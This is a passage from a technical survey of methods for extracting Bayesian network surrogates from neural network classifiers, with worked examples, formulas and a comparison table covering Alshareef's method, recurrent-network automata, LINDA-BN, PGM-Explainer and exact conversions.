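| 2 | 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 19,683 |
| 3 | 4 | 64 | 262,144 |
| 5 | 5 | 3,125 | 30,517,578,125 |

Each row has one probability per label. The builder fills it by counting, as for the other nodes. For a label $y$ and a combination $c$ of the parents' intervals,

$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_c}$$

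where $N_c$ is the number of training inputs with combination $c$ and $N_{y,c}$ is the number of those with label $y$.

Alshareef counts the true training labels, not the labels that the original network predicts. If the network classifies an image of a 4 as a 9, the image still adds one to the count for 4. The class node therefore uses the network's hidden features to estimate the image's true class, not the class the network would predict. Counting either set of labels will give nearly the same table if the network makes few mistakes on its training data. Still, counting the network's own labels would make the copy more faithful, and it takes almost no extra computation because the network has to process every training image anyway.

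### From pixels to a label

One of Alshareef's illustrations uses a digit classifier with three chosen layers, "conv2d", "activation" and "dense", and three features per layer with three intervals each. An image enters the original network as 784 pixel values. The network runs up to the dense layer, and the software records the activations of the three layers. The software then projects these activations onto the nine features, using the means and directions it found on the training data.

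Next, the software finds the interval for each feature. If the first dense feature has the value −2.3, say, and its cuts lie at −1 and 1.5, the feature is in interval 0. The image has now become a list of nine small numbers. In Alshareef's example the list is

$$r = (1, 2, 1,\; 1, 1, 2,\; 0, 2, 1)$$

with three numbers for each layer, in order. Alshareef describes them as the most probable intervals for the nine nodes, but no probability is involved yet. The image and the original network's weights fix all nine.

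The last step is to look up the label in the class node's probability table. If the class node has only the deepest features as parents, the row to use is (0, 2, 1), one of 27. If it has all nine features as parents, the row is the one that matches the whole list, out of 19,683. The prediction is the label with the highest probability in that row. Alshareef lists the results for the first fifteen MNIST test images with the smaller table. The surrogate labels eleven correctly, and its mistakes include a 0 labelled as a 6 and a 5 labelled as an 8.

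For every prediction, the surrogate needs the original network's weights up to the deepest chosen layer, which in Alshareef's experiments is a dense layer near the output. The surrogate replaces only the layers after that one.

### What the classifier computes

Alshareef passes the nine intervals to a general inference engine for Bayesian networks. When the class node is connected only to the deepest features, almost all of the network's probability tables cancel out of the label calculation. Alshareef describes the result as a product of tables from across the whole graph, which is true of the joint probability.

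Let $r_i$ be the observed interval of feature $i$, and let $c$ be the part of $r$ that belongs to the class node's parents. The joint probability of a label and the nine intervals is

$$P(y, r) = P(y \mid c)\,\prod_i P(r_i \mid \text{parents of } r_i)$$

The product over the features doesn't contain $y$. To get $P(r)$, one adds this expression up over all labels. The probabilities in a row of the class node's table add up to 1, so

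$$P(r) = \prod_i P(r_i \mid \text{parents of } r_i)$$

Dividing the first expression by the second leaves

$$P(y \mid r) = P(y \mid c) = \frac{N_{y,c}}{N_c}$$

The surrogate finds one row of one table and returns the most common label in that row. Under either connection scheme, the arrows between hidden features and the features' tables don't affect the prediction, as long as every feature is observed and the class node has no children. In many other Bayesian network classifiers, arrows run from the class node to the features, so the label appears in the features' tables and those tables do affect the prediction.

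The one practical exception is when $P(r)$ is zero, because the derivation divides by it. This can happen, for example, when the deepest features of a test image form a common combination, but the features in the previous layer form one that never led to it in training. An inference engine then has to divide zero by zero, even though the class node's row may be based on hundreds of images. Looking up the row directly avoids the problem.

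An experiment in the thesis agrees with the derivation. Alshareef moved one feature at a time into a neighbouring interval, held the others fixed, and counted how many predicted labels changed. When the class node was connected only to the deepest features, moving a feature in the preceding layer changed no labels, and accuracy stayed at 73.9%. The same was true of every other feature without an arrow into the class node. The moved feature is connected to the class node indirectly, through the deepest features, but it had no effect because the deepest features were already known. The result would be the same for any original network and dataset, so it is a check on the software and provides no evidence about which features the original network uses.

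Alshareef recommends connecting the class node to the deepest features and adding more layers and features as needed. Because of the cancellation, adding features to the deepest layer can improve the predictions, but adding layers before it can't change any label. Someone who only needs labels can therefore build a histogram classifier without a graph, by recording one layer, projecting it, dividing the resulting features into intervals, and counting how often each class occurs in each combination of intervals.

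With all features as parents, a program can save memory by storing only the lookup rows that occur in training. It then needs at most one row per training image, however many features there are. This removes the computational limit that stopped Alshareef at nine features with four intervals, but most combinations of feature values will still have no data.

### A worked example

Take two features with two intervals each and 100 training inputs, 50 in class A and 50 in class B. Both features have their cut at 0, with negative values in interval 0 and the rest in interval 1. The counts are as follows:

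| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class A | Class B | P(A) | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 38 | 2 | 0.95 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 6 | 0.60 | A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 38 | 0.05 | B |

The surrogate labels 38 + 9 + 4 + 38 = 89 of the 100 inputs correctly. No other rule based on these intervals can do better on the same inputs, because it has to give every input in a row the same label, and the surrogate already picks the commonest one. To get above 89%, the builder has to change the features or the cuts. In general, the training accuracy with $N$ inputs is

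$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_c \max_y N_{y,c}$$

This number is misleading when the rows contain few training inputs each. If every training input had its own row, the number would be 100% even if the labels were random. Only inputs that were not used to build the surrogate give a fair measure of accuracy.

An input with feature values −0.1 and −3 belongs to the first row, so the surrogate predicts A with probability 0.95. Feature 1 can fall to −50 without changing the label or the probability. If it instead rises from −0.1 to 0.1, the input moves to the third row and the prediction becomes B with probability 0.80. The output is constant within each box of intervals and changes abruptly at the edges, which also affects how the surrogate responds to attacks.

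Crossing a boundary doesn't always change the label. If feature 2 changes from −3 to 3, the input moves to the second row, where A is still the most likely label, with probability 0.60. In this table the label depends only on feature 1, so a surrogate that used only that feature would also get 89 inputs right.

The rows also depend on how common each class is in the training data. Alshareef notes that the training set should be balanced if one expects all classes to be equally common. Reweighting the counts is another option. If class B is twice as common as class A in use, but the inputs within each class look the same as before, the counts for B can be doubled. The second row then changes from 9 for A and 6 for B to 9 for A and 12 for B, and the prediction changes to B.

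### When some features are unknown

The rest of the graph matters when at least one of the class node's parents is unknown. In ordinary use, the original network supplies every feature, so all the parents are known. Some are unknown when someone asks a hypothetical question, such as how fixing one early feature would shift the labels, a type of query Berthier and colleagues propose. Some would also be unknown if someone stopped the original network early to save computation.

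The prediction is then an average over rows. If $o$ stands for the known intervals,

$$P(y \mid o) = \sum_c P(y \mid c)\,P(c \mid o)$$

where the sum covers every possible combination $c$ of the class node's parents. The weights $P(c \mid o)$ come from the tables of the hidden features, so any false independence assumption in the graph now affects the prediction.

In the worked example, suppose that only feature 1 is known, and that it is in interval 0. If both features come from the first chosen layer, the Bayesian network treats them as independent. Feature 2 is in interval 0 for 45 of the 100 training inputs, so

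$$P(A \mid \text{feature 1} = 0) = 0.45 \times 0.95 + 0.55 \times 0.60 \approx 0.758$$

A direct count gives about 0.855 instead, since 47 of the 55 inputs with feature 1 in interval 0 belong to class A. The Bayesian network is off by almost ten percentage points because the two features are strongly dependent. Both features fall in the same interval for 80 of the 100 inputs. The predicted label is still A, but it could have changed if the counts had been less lopsided.

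### Rows with few or no training images

If a class node has five parent features with five intervals each, its probability table has 3,125 rows. The 60,000 MNIST training images average about 19 per row, spread over ten labels. With nine features and four intervals each, the table has 262,144 rows, more than four for every training image. Even if every image fell in a different row, 77% of the rows would be empty, and in practice the share is higher.

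The fraction of training images that are alone in their rows estimates how often new images will land in empty rows. Removing such an image from the training set would empty its row, so the surrogate would have had no data for that image had it been new. If 3,000 of the 60,000 training images are alone in their rows, about 5% of new images can be expected to land in empty rows. The share of rows that are empty is a poor estimate of this rate, because new images, like the training images, tend to fall into the common combinations.

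Outer intervals make the problem worse. Adding two to each feature's four ordinary intervals increases the table for nine features to $6^9$ rows, or about ten million. Rows that include an outer interval are normally empty, so an image with an extreme value in even one parent feature has no counts from which to predict a label.

Alshareef's formula gives zero divided by zero for an empty row. The thesis requires the dataset to be "large enough" but adds no pseudocount and gives no fallback label. The MNIST training set is far too small to fill the largest table in the experiments. The results don't include the number of test images that fell in empty rows, so it is unclear how many of the reported predictions were based on any data.

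How the classifier handles those images depends on the software. Alshareef implemented it in a version of DeepConcolic, which relies on an older release of pomegranate. The newer, PyTorch-based version of pomegranate gives categorical distributions a pseudocount of 0 by default, so users must enable smoothing if they want it. One can test any implementation by leaving one combination out of a small training table and then predicting its label.

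Smoothing adds a pseudocount to every cell of the class node's table, as it does for the hidden features. In the worked example, a pseudocount of 1 lowers the probability of B from 0.80 to 0.71 in the third row, but only from 0.95 to 0.93 in the fourth, which has eight times as many inputs. With ten labels, the correction can be large. If a row has a single image, the probability of that image's label falls from 1 to 2/11, or 0.18.

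However, this kind of smoothing barely changes the predicted labels. Adding the same number to every count doesn't change which count is largest, so predictions stay the same in every row that has data. In an empty row, every label gets the same probability. Programs often break such ties by choosing the first label, so on MNIST they would label every image in an empty row as a 0.

A more useful fallback borrows information from a smaller table. Suppose all the features are parents of the class node, and let $d$ be the part of $c$ that belongs to the deepest layer. The builder can fill a second table for the deepest features alone and combine the two:

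$$P(y \mid c) = \frac{N_{y,c} + s\,P(y \mid d)}{N_c + s}$$

The number $s$ sets how many images the smaller table counts for, and the builder can choose it by checking accuracy on held-out data. If the full row is empty, the formula gives the probability from the smaller table. If the full row has one image, of class A, and the smaller table gives A a probability of 0.2, then with $s = 4$ the probability of A becomes $(1 + 0.8)/5 = 0.36$. In a two-class problem the prediction would be B, so a single image no longer decides the label.

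A supervised learning model can also replace the class node's conditional probability table. The textbook Foundations of Computational Agents suggests this for nodes with many parents, because counts with pseudocounts can overfit there, especially if some combinations of parent values have few examples. A decision tree, for instance, splits the data on one feature at a time and can stop before the groups get too small, so many rare combinations share one estimate. The class node can keep all its parents, and a small tree is still easy to read.

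Finally, the surrogate can leave an image unlabelled if it lands in an empty row. Berthier and colleagues interpret zero entries in the hidden features' tables as missing training examples, and an empty row in the class node's table can be interpreted the same way. Anyone using this option should report the number of unlabelled images and count them as errors when comparing the surrogate's accuracy with that of the original network, which has to label every image.

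## Other ways to extract a probabilistic model

The Liverpool method observes the original network's activations without changing them. Several other methods change something inside the network or in its inputs to see what follows, and one works directly from a classifier's weights. The choice often depends on which parts of the classifier are accessible. For example, a classifier behind a web service returns labels but not activations.

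### Switching features off inside the network

Counts alone can't distinguish causation from correlation. If two hidden features both respond to grass in the background, they rise and fall together even if neither affects the other. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) try to address this problem by altering activations at random and fitting a Bayesian network to the outcomes.

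They first train autoencoders, small neural networks that squeeze their input into a compact code and then try to rebuild the input from it. Each of several convolutional layers gets its own autoencoder, starting with the layer nearest the input. The code consists of feature maps, which show where in the picture a feature is active. Training rewards maps that are sparse and smooth, so that a person has some chance of interpreting them, and it penalises differences between the rebuilt activations and the real ones. Above all, it penalises changes to the network's output. If $a$ stands for a layer's activations, $d(c(a))$ for the rebuilt version and $r$ for the rest of the network, the main penalty is

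$$\text{KL}\big(r(a)\,\|\,r(d(c(a)))\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are the same. PCA has no KL term, so it can discard low-variance directions that the later layers depend on.

The software then intervenes on the network by setting each feature map to zero with probability 0.1, independently of the others, for each training image. It records the values of the maps in later layers, averages each map to a single number, and assigns that number to one of two intervals. The graph has the same shape as a Liverpool graph, except that the true class label is a parent of the first level. Because the software chooses at random which maps to zero, any later change associated with zeroing a map is an effect of it. But most values in the dataset are not set by an intervention, so correlations can still influence the tables.

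With the finished Bayesian network, Harradon and colleagues estimate how much each feature matters to the output. The effect of setting feature $X$ to $x$ on an output $y$ is

$$P(y \mid do(x)) - P(y)$$

where $do(x)$ means that someone sets the feature from outside, as opposed to observing it. They average this over the values of $X$, weighted by how probable each value is given everything observed about the image. Suppose a "head" feature is on in half of all images, nothing else affects both it and the output, and the network reports a pedestrian with probability 0.9 when the feature is on and 0.5 when it is off. Overall, the network reports a pedestrian 70% of the time. Once it has reported one, the probability that the feature was on is $0.45/0.70 \approx 0.64$, and the expected effect is $0.64 \times 0.2 - 0.36 \times 0.2 \approx 0.06$. If the output is not part of the evidence, both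 weights are 0.5 and the effects cancel to exactly zero. Anyone reimplementing the measure has to get this detail right.

In a pedestrian detector based on VGG16, a standard 16-layer image classifier, the largest expected effect was 0.175. A feature that seemed to respond to a person's outline scored 0.097, and one for feet scored only 0.0007, so visible feet appear to matter little to this detector. The published list has 14 active features, with at most four on any level. With two intervals per feature, a node that depends only on the listed features of one level needs at most 16 rows in its probability table. Harradon and colleagues don't report how often their Bayesian network gives the same label as the original network, so it is hard to know how far to trust the effects computed from it.

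### One variable per layer

The tables in a Liverpool graph grow exponentially with the number of features per layer. *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation* (Konforti, Shpigler et al., 2021) avoids this by giving each layer a single variable with many values. For a fully connected network, a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped distributions, sorts each layer's activation vectors into clusters. The layer's variable records which cluster the activation vector belongs to. These variables form a chain, with a table of transition probabilities from each layer's clusters to the next layer's.

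Their example is a six-layer network for CIFAR-10 with 40 clusters per layer. The chain's tables have $39 + 5 \times 40 \times 39 = 7{,}839$ free parameters, while a Liverpool graph with five features per layer and five intervals needs 125,020 for only three layers. The saving is smaller than it looks, because each cluster also needs a mean and a spread for every neuron, or 80,000 parameters for a layer of 1,000 neurons. These parameters describe individual clusters, and their number doesn't grow with combinations of values, so they are much easier to estimate than rows of a table.

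For any image, the Viterbi algorithm finds the most probable sequence of clusters, which can help locate an error. In one case, the network labelled a car as a truck. At the third layer, the image was in a cluster whose members go on to either car or truck clusters. The car had an unusual rear that looked like the front of a truck, and from the next layer on, the image was in truck clusters.

Convolutional networks are harder, since every location in the picture has its own activation vector. Konforti and colleagues assign each location to a cluster, which they call a visual word, but exact inference over all the locations is infeasible. They settle for counting which words of an earlier layer occur in the patch that feeds a word in a later layer. To explain a later word $s$, they give each earlier word $t$ the score

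$$Q_t \,\log\frac{P(t \mid s)}{P(t)}$$

where $Q_t$ is the number of times $t$ occurs in the patch, and the fraction compares how common $t$ is around $s$ with how common it is in general. A word that occurs 6 times and is four times as common as usual scores $6 \log 4 \approx 8.3$. A background word that occurs 20 times but is only 1.1 times as common as usual scores 1.9. The highest-scoring words in each layer make up the graph that a person looks at.

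One graph shows VGG-16 mistaking a pineapple for a swing, and the most influential words near the output include one for vertical rope shapes. The researchers named the words after looking at typical patches for each cluster. Large networks need large dictionaries, with up to 1,500 words in a layer here. Because of memory limits, Konforti and colleagues built separate models, each covering one class and the classes the network confuses it with.

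On ResNet20, a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10, the study's classifier based on visual words from the last modelled layer comes close to the original network's error rate of 8.8%. This is a separate linear classifier that takes word counts as input, so its accuracy is not evidence about the transition tables. The study reports no agreement or attack figures for the graphs.

ResNet20 has skip connections, which Alshareef's version of the Liverpool method rules out. Konforti and colleagues handle them by recording activations just after each skip connection rejoins the main path. The activations at each of these points alone determine everything that follows, so choosing layers this way should also work for a Liverpool surrogate.

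### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as the words of a film review, one item at a time, and updates a vector called the hidden state after each item. *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (Dong, Zhang et al., 2019) converts such networks into probabilistic automata, which have a finite set of states and a probability for each move from one state to another. Copying an automaton's state variable once per time step turns it into a chain-shaped Bayesian network.

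The method first runs the training texts through the network and groups the hidden states into $K$ clusters. Each text becomes a sequence of clusters with the network's label at the end. The software arranges these sequences in a tree, where each branch records how many texts began in the same way. If 80 sequences begin with cluster $a$, and 50 of them continue with $a$ and 30 with $b$, the two moves have probabilities $50/80 = 0.625$ and $30/80 = 0.375$. At this stage the tree only stores the training data. To generalise, the software merges two nodes if they end in the same cluster and the probabilities of everything that can follow are similar enough. The tolerance is wider for nodes with few texts, because their frequencies are less reliable.

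The builder specifies how closely the automaton should agree with the network. The software starts with two clusters and adds one at a time until the automaton agrees that closely or time runs out. This procedure is sensible for any surrogate, and a builder using the Liverpool method could choose the number of intervals the same way.

To label a new review, the software follows the review's sequence of clusters through the automaton, then computes the probability of ending at each label from the state reached. For one film review, the automaton gave "positive" a probability of 0.846. The automaton needs the recurrent network's hidden states to label a review, so, like a Liverpool surrogate, it can't replace the network.

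Dong and colleagues tested 20 networks on seven artificial grammars, a bracket-matching task and two collections of film reviews. The automata they extracted agreed with the networks on 94.3% of test inputs on average. An earlier method that extracts automata without probabilities reached only 52% to 65% in their comparison. A different exact-learning method did about three percentage points better than their method on the artificial tasks, but exceeded the 400-second time limit on both sets of reviews.

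These are some of the best agreement figures for any method of this kind, but they need to be compared with a simpler baseline. A recurrent classifier computes its label from the last hidden state alone, and the automaton is given the cluster of that state. Assigning each final cluster its most common label might do nearly as well, but the study does not include this among its three baselines. The automaton can also become too large to read. For the IMDB film reviews, it has five states with two clusters and 1,505 with ten.

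The automata can also help detect adversarial texts. Dong and colleagues divide the automaton's probability for the network's label by its probability for all other labels, and flag the text when the ratio is low. They tested this on 1,000 ordinary and 1,000 altered reviews from each of two collections. The chance that an altered review had a lower ratio than an ordinary one was about 0.85 for one collection and 0.93 for the other, where guessing would give 0.5. The method relies on attacks stopping just past the network's decision boundary. An attacker who knew about the detector could move texts further past the boundary, but Dong and colleagues didn't test this.

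### Probing one prediction from outside

When the activations are unavailable, one can still vary the inputs and record the classifier's outputs. *An Interpretable Probabilistic Approach for Demystifying Black-box Predictive Models* (Moreira, Chou et al., 2020) presents LINDA-BN, which builds a small Bayesian network around a single input. LINDA-BN makes 300 copies of the input, shifts every feature of each copy by a random amount of up to 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and labels the copies with the classifier. It then divides each feature's range into four intervals, each containing a quarter of the copies.

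Unlike the Liverpool method, LINDA-BN learns the arrows from the data. It looks for a graph with a high BIC score,

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid \text{graph, tables}) - \frac{\log n}{2}\,d$$

where $n$ is the number of copies and $d$ the number of free numbers in the tables. The second term stops the search from adding arrows that barely improve the fit. A procedure called hill climbing adds, removes or reverses one arrow at a time for as long as the score improves. If the result has more than ten nodes, the user only sees the Markov blanket of the class node: its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Given their values, nothing else in the graph carries information about the class.

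Moreira and colleagues also propose four rules for judging a prediction from its graph:

- If nearly all copies get the same label and the features point to the class node, confidence is high.
- If the class node has no connection to any feature, the prediction is unreliable.
- If most copies get a different label from the original input, the input is probably close to a decision boundary.
- If the original label wins only narrowly, the prediction is uncertain.

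They tested the rules on a diabetes classifier with 73.8% accuracy and a breast cancer classifier with 98.4%, and concluded that the last two rules mostly pick out mistakes. Their table gives little support for this. In the diabetes test set, 57% of the false positives and 86% of the false negatives got the high-confidence rating, compared with 76% of the correctly identified diabetes cases. The rating measures whether the label survives small changes to the input, and a wrong label can survive them if the classifier is wrong throughout the surrounding region. The rating also depends on the size of the changes. 92% of the diabetes cases rate as high confidence with very small changes, but only about a tenth do with changes of up to half the scale.

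When all 300 copies get the same label, the graph is unreliable because the data contain no evidence about which features matter. This happens for exactly the predictions with the highest confidence. In one breast cancer example, the class node has six parents and the copies show full confidence in one label. The BIC score subtracts $\log(300)/2 \approx 2.9$ for each free parameter, and parents can improve the log-likelihood of a two-label class node by at most $300 \log 2 \approx 208$. Four parents with four intervals each would already incur a penalty of 730. The six arrows therefore probably appeared because the label never varied and the score did not distinguish between graphs. Checking that the copies received more than one label would catch this problem before the graph is interpreted.

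*PGM-Explainer* (Vu and Thai, 2020) applies a similar idea to graph neural networks, which classify data made up of linked items, such as accounts that rate each other on a trading site. It replaces the features of randomly chosen items with the average over all items, records which items it altered and which predictions changed noticeably, and repeats this 400 to 4,000 times. It ignores items more than a few links from the target, because they cannot affect the prediction for the target. It then discards further items with pairwise tests of independence and finds a graph by hill climbing with the BIC score.

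Unlike a list of importance scores, the resulting tables can express combinations of features. In one example, the Bayesian network's probability for an item's predicted role rises from 47.2% to 65.8% once the state of one neighbour is known. Vu and Thai also prove that their filtering step keeps every item in the target's Markov blanket. The proof assumes that some Bayesian network expresses all the independences in the data exactly and that the independence tests are always correct, which is optimistic with a thousand samples.

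Vu and Thai compared PGM-Explainer with SHAP, a common method that adds up each feature's separate contribution, and with GNNExplainer, which was made for graph neural networks. On artificial data, where the right explanation is known, they scored each method by the share of its selected items that were correct. They designed one dataset so that no single neighbour determines an item's role, and on it PGM-Explainer scored 0.953, SHAP 0.741 and GNNExplainer 0.612. PGM-Explainer beat the published GNNExplainer scores by less than 0.01 on two of the other five datasets. On real trading data, an explanation for why an account seems trustworthy should point to accounts that gave it good ratings. Among the top three accounts each method selected, 87% of PGM-Explainer's and 54% of SHAP's met this test.

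Both experiments score which items PGM-Explainer chooses, but they don't measure whether the probabilities in its tables match what the graph neural network does. The results therefore support PGM-Explainer more as a way to find important inputs than as a surrogate.

### Matching a classifier's weights

For one simple kind of classifier, a Bayesian network can reproduce the probabilities exactly. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results to a constant and converts the sum into a probability:

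$$F(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n)}}$$

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, translate it into a naive Bayes model, a Bayesian network in which the class node is the only parent of every feature. With features that are either 0 or 1, the two models give the same class probabilities on every complete input if the constant matches and each weight satisfies

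$$w_i = \log\frac{P(x_i = 1 \mid c)\;P(x_i = 0 \mid \bar c)}{P(x_i = 1 \mid \bar c)\;P(x_i = 0 \mid c)}$$

where $c$ is the positive class and $\bar c$ the negative one.

The weights don't determine the naive Bayes model, which has $2n+1$ free numbers to the classifier's $n+1$. In an example with weights $w_0 = -1.16$, $w_1 = 2.23$ and $w_2 = -0.20$, both of the following models match the classifier, up to rounding:

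| | $P(c)$ | $P(x_1{=}1 \mid c)$ | $P(x_1{=}1 \mid \bar c)$ | $P(x_2{=}1 \mid c)$ | $P(x_2{=}1 \mid \bar c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

If both features are 1, either model gives the positive class a probability of about 0.70. If the first feature is missing and the second is 1, Model 1 gives 0.47 and Model 2 gives 0.35. To choose between such models, Khosravi and colleagues use a method they call naive conformant learning, which finds the matching model that makes a dataset of feature values most probable. The search is a geometric program, a type of optimisation problem whose true optimum software can find. The method therefore needs some data and either the classifier's weights or enough query results to work them out.

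The benefit is a principled way to handle missing features. Khosravi and colleagues removed between 20% and 80% of the features in five datasets and compared their method with filling in typical values. On a DNA dataset with 60% of features missing, their method reached an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 76.6, against 66.2 for filling in the mean. On census data with 80% missing, it did worse, scoring 73.5 against 76.0.

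Logistic regression has no hidden layers, so this method doesn't extract a Bayesian network from a deep classifier. The final layer of a deep classifier is a multi-class logistic regression on the last hidden layer, and the method extends to several classes, so in principle it could be applied there. But the method requires binary features, and making the activations binary would change the classifier, so the Bayesian network would no longer match the original exactly.

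### Named concepts and sparse features

Most of the hidden features above have no names until someone looks at examples and guesses. Much recent work instead starts from concepts that people have already named. *DiConStruct* (2024) trains a surrogate to reproduce the score of a two-class black-box classifier through a causal graph over such concepts. This training aims directly at agreement with the classifier, whereas Alshareef's class node is estimated from counts of true labels. The method needs training data with concept labels, and the concepts that point to the output must account for everything the classifier does.

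Other designs build the concepts into the classifier from the start. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, then predicts the label from those alone. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) criticises the usual assumption that every concept directly causes the label, and replaces it with a causal model. Alshareef similarly makes every feature a parent of the class node, but only for prediction.

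*Neural Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) puts a probabilistic circuit on top of the concepts. A probabilistic circuit is a network of sums and products that represents a full joint distribution. According to *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026), it can answer many probability questions in one or a few passes, at the cost of restrictions on its structure. Ordinary Bayesian networks offer no such guarantee of speed. A neural network estimates the probability of each attribute $a_k$, such as the colour or shape of a road sign, and the circuit, which one can learn from data or write by hand from rules, supplies the probability of a class given the attributes:

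$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a)\prod_k P(a_k \mid x)$$

This is the same averaging over rows that a class node performs when its parents are unknown.

Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, show that an attack on the image can't shift the circuit's class probabilities further than it shifts the attribute probabilities. If it moves 10% of the probability from "red, circle, slash" to "blue, circle, slash", no more than 10% can move between classes. They conclude that robustness depends only on the part that recognises attributes. Strictly, this is true only of the upper limit on the shift, because the actual shift also depends on how the circuit uses the attributes. A circuit that ignored them would be useless as a classifier, but no attack on the image could change its output. A Liverpool surrogate is in a similar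 position, because it relies on features computed by the original network.

Chen and Zhao also propose a more robust way to combine the two parts, which works like an error-correcting code. If the common attribute combinations of any two classes differ in at least three attributes, a rare combination one attribute away from a class can count towards that class. For example, a no-entry sign that the recogniser labels as blue is still closest to the no-entry class. They report better accuracy than other concept bottleneck models under three kinds of attack on the attribute recogniser, in which the attacker has full knowledge of it. Their method does not extract a model from a finished classifier, because the recogniser has to be trained with attribute labels. *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (2026) cites research on distilling neural networks into circuits, including work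 on deep generative models, which produce data instead of labelling it.

Language models have no ready-made list of concepts, so researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation vector using a large dictionary of features, only a few of them active at once. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, train one on the middle layer of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model from 2019. They take the 64 most active features and fit graphs without cycles, with 226 to 260 arrows, in which each feature is approximately a weighted sum of its parents. They report that removing well-connected features has 5.65 times the effect of removing random ones, compared with a ratio of 1.03 when both sets are random.

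That ratio is weak evidence about GPT-2. The test removes a feature from the fitted equations, not from the language model, so each "effect" is the feature's value times a weight in the graph. Random features often have no outgoing arrows, which makes their effect zero and the ratio large, as Meherab and colleagues partly acknowledge. All 64 features also come from one layer, whose values don't feed into each other, so an arrow between two of them can't be a step in the model's computation.

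*When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) reports a more relevant measurement, the effect of features on logits, which are the raw scores before softmax. It trains a sparse autoencoder together with a graph of its features. Removing one leading feature had an average effect of 3.91 logits, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, and the advantage shrank as more features were included. So a graph can help produce more influential features, which might be better nodes for a Bayesian network than principal components. Someone would still have to build that network and measure its agreement with the model.

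### Choosing a method

To explain a single decision by a classifier that can only be queried, PGM-Explainer is the better-supported choice for graph data, and LINDA-BN, without its confidence rules, is an option for tabular data. For a surrogate that covers all inputs, the automata of Dong and colleagues have the strongest agreement results among these alternatives, but only for recurrent networks. Someone with full access to an image classifier could reasonably start with the Liverpool method and add the output penalty and random interventions from Harradon and colleagues if the principal components predict poorly.

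| Method | Access needed | Inputs covered | Do the nodes have human meaning? | Tested under attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liverpool surrogates | Activations, training data | All | No | Yes |
| Harradon and colleagues | Activations, and the ability to change them | All | Sometimes, after looking at examples | No |
| Konforti and colleagues | Activations | All, or a few classes at a time in large networks | Sometimes, after looking at examples | No |
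| Dong and colleagues | Hidden states of a recurrent network | All | No | Only as a detector, and not against attacks designed to evade it |
| LINDA-BN (Moreira and colleagues) | Queries only | One | Yes, they are input features | No |
| PGM-Explainer (Vu and Thai) | Queries only | One | Yes, they are items in the input | No |
| Naive conformant learning (Khosravi and colleagues) | Weights of a logistic regression, feature data | All | As much as the input features do | No |
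| Causal concept graphs (Meherab and colleagues) | Activations of one layer | One dataset at a time | Not named | No |
| Robust neural probabilistic circuits (Chen and Zhao) | Attribute labels, and a new network to train | All | Yes | Yes, with attacks on the attribute recogniser |

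## Exact conversions and what they allow

The exact match between logistic regression and naive Bayes works only for a classifier with no hidden layers. Two other methods give an exact correspondence for deeper networks. The first gives every neuron a probabilistic meaning, but the resulting models have at least as many variables as the network has neurons. The second converts restricted kinds of classifier into diagrams that return the same label as the classifier for every input. Software can then use such a diagram to compute the exact minimum number of input changes needed to alter a label.

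### Neurons as averages

*A Connection between Feed-Forward Neural Networks and Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Schlesinger, 2017) treats the output of a sigmoid neuron, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, as an expectation, the average value of a random variable that is 1 with probability $\sigma(a)$ and 0 otherwise. Schlesinger does not treat the output as a probability because the next layer multiplies it by an arbitrary weight, and a probability times an arbitrary weight has no clear statistical meaning. Averages can be weighted and added. The same idea works for tanh neurons, with the values −1 and +1, and for ReLU neurons if one first approximates each by a sum of sigmoid neurons.

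This turns the neural network into a Bayesian network with the same arrows and one random variable per neuron. Each variable's conditional probabilities come from a formula containing the neuron's weights, so there are no tables to fill. With one hidden layer $z$, the Bayesian network's answer for input $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z P(y \mid z)\,P(z \mid x)$$

The sum has a term for every combination of hidden values, or $2^{100}$ terms for 100 hidden neurons. The neural network's forward pass is a shortcut that replaces the hidden values by their averages $\bar z(x)$:

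$$P(y \mid x) \approx P(y \mid \bar z(x))$$

With more hidden layers, the forward pass repeats the shortcut at each one.

The two answers can differ substantially. Suppose a hidden neuron is 1 with probability 0.45 and feeds an output neuron with weight 10 and bias −4. The Bayesian network averages the two possible outputs and gets $0.45\,\sigma(6) + 0.55\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.46$. The neural network averages the hidden neuron's value before applying $\sigma$ and gets $\sigma(10 \times 0.45 - 4) = \sigma(0.5) \approx 0.62$. With a cut-off of one half, they return different labels. Schlesinger's result identifies what the forward pass of any feed-forward network approximates, but it doesn't guarantee that the approximation is good.

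Schlesinger also trained these Bayesian networks directly, by sampling hidden values at random instead of averaging them, as ordinary training does. On CIFAR-10, a Bayesian network of sigmoid neurons labelled 69.6% of test images correctly, compared with 67.5% for the matching neural network. The gap between training and test accuracy was also smaller, at 9.9 percentage points instead of 17.6. With ReLU neurons built from sigmoids, the Bayesian network scored 72.6% and the matching neural network 71.5%, but an ordinary ReLU network reached 74.3%. Sampling therefore reduced overfitting but did not produce the most accurate classifier. These results are for networks trained by sampling, and reinterpreting a finished classifier as a Bayesian network and then computing the exact sums produces a different classifier.

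### An infinite tree

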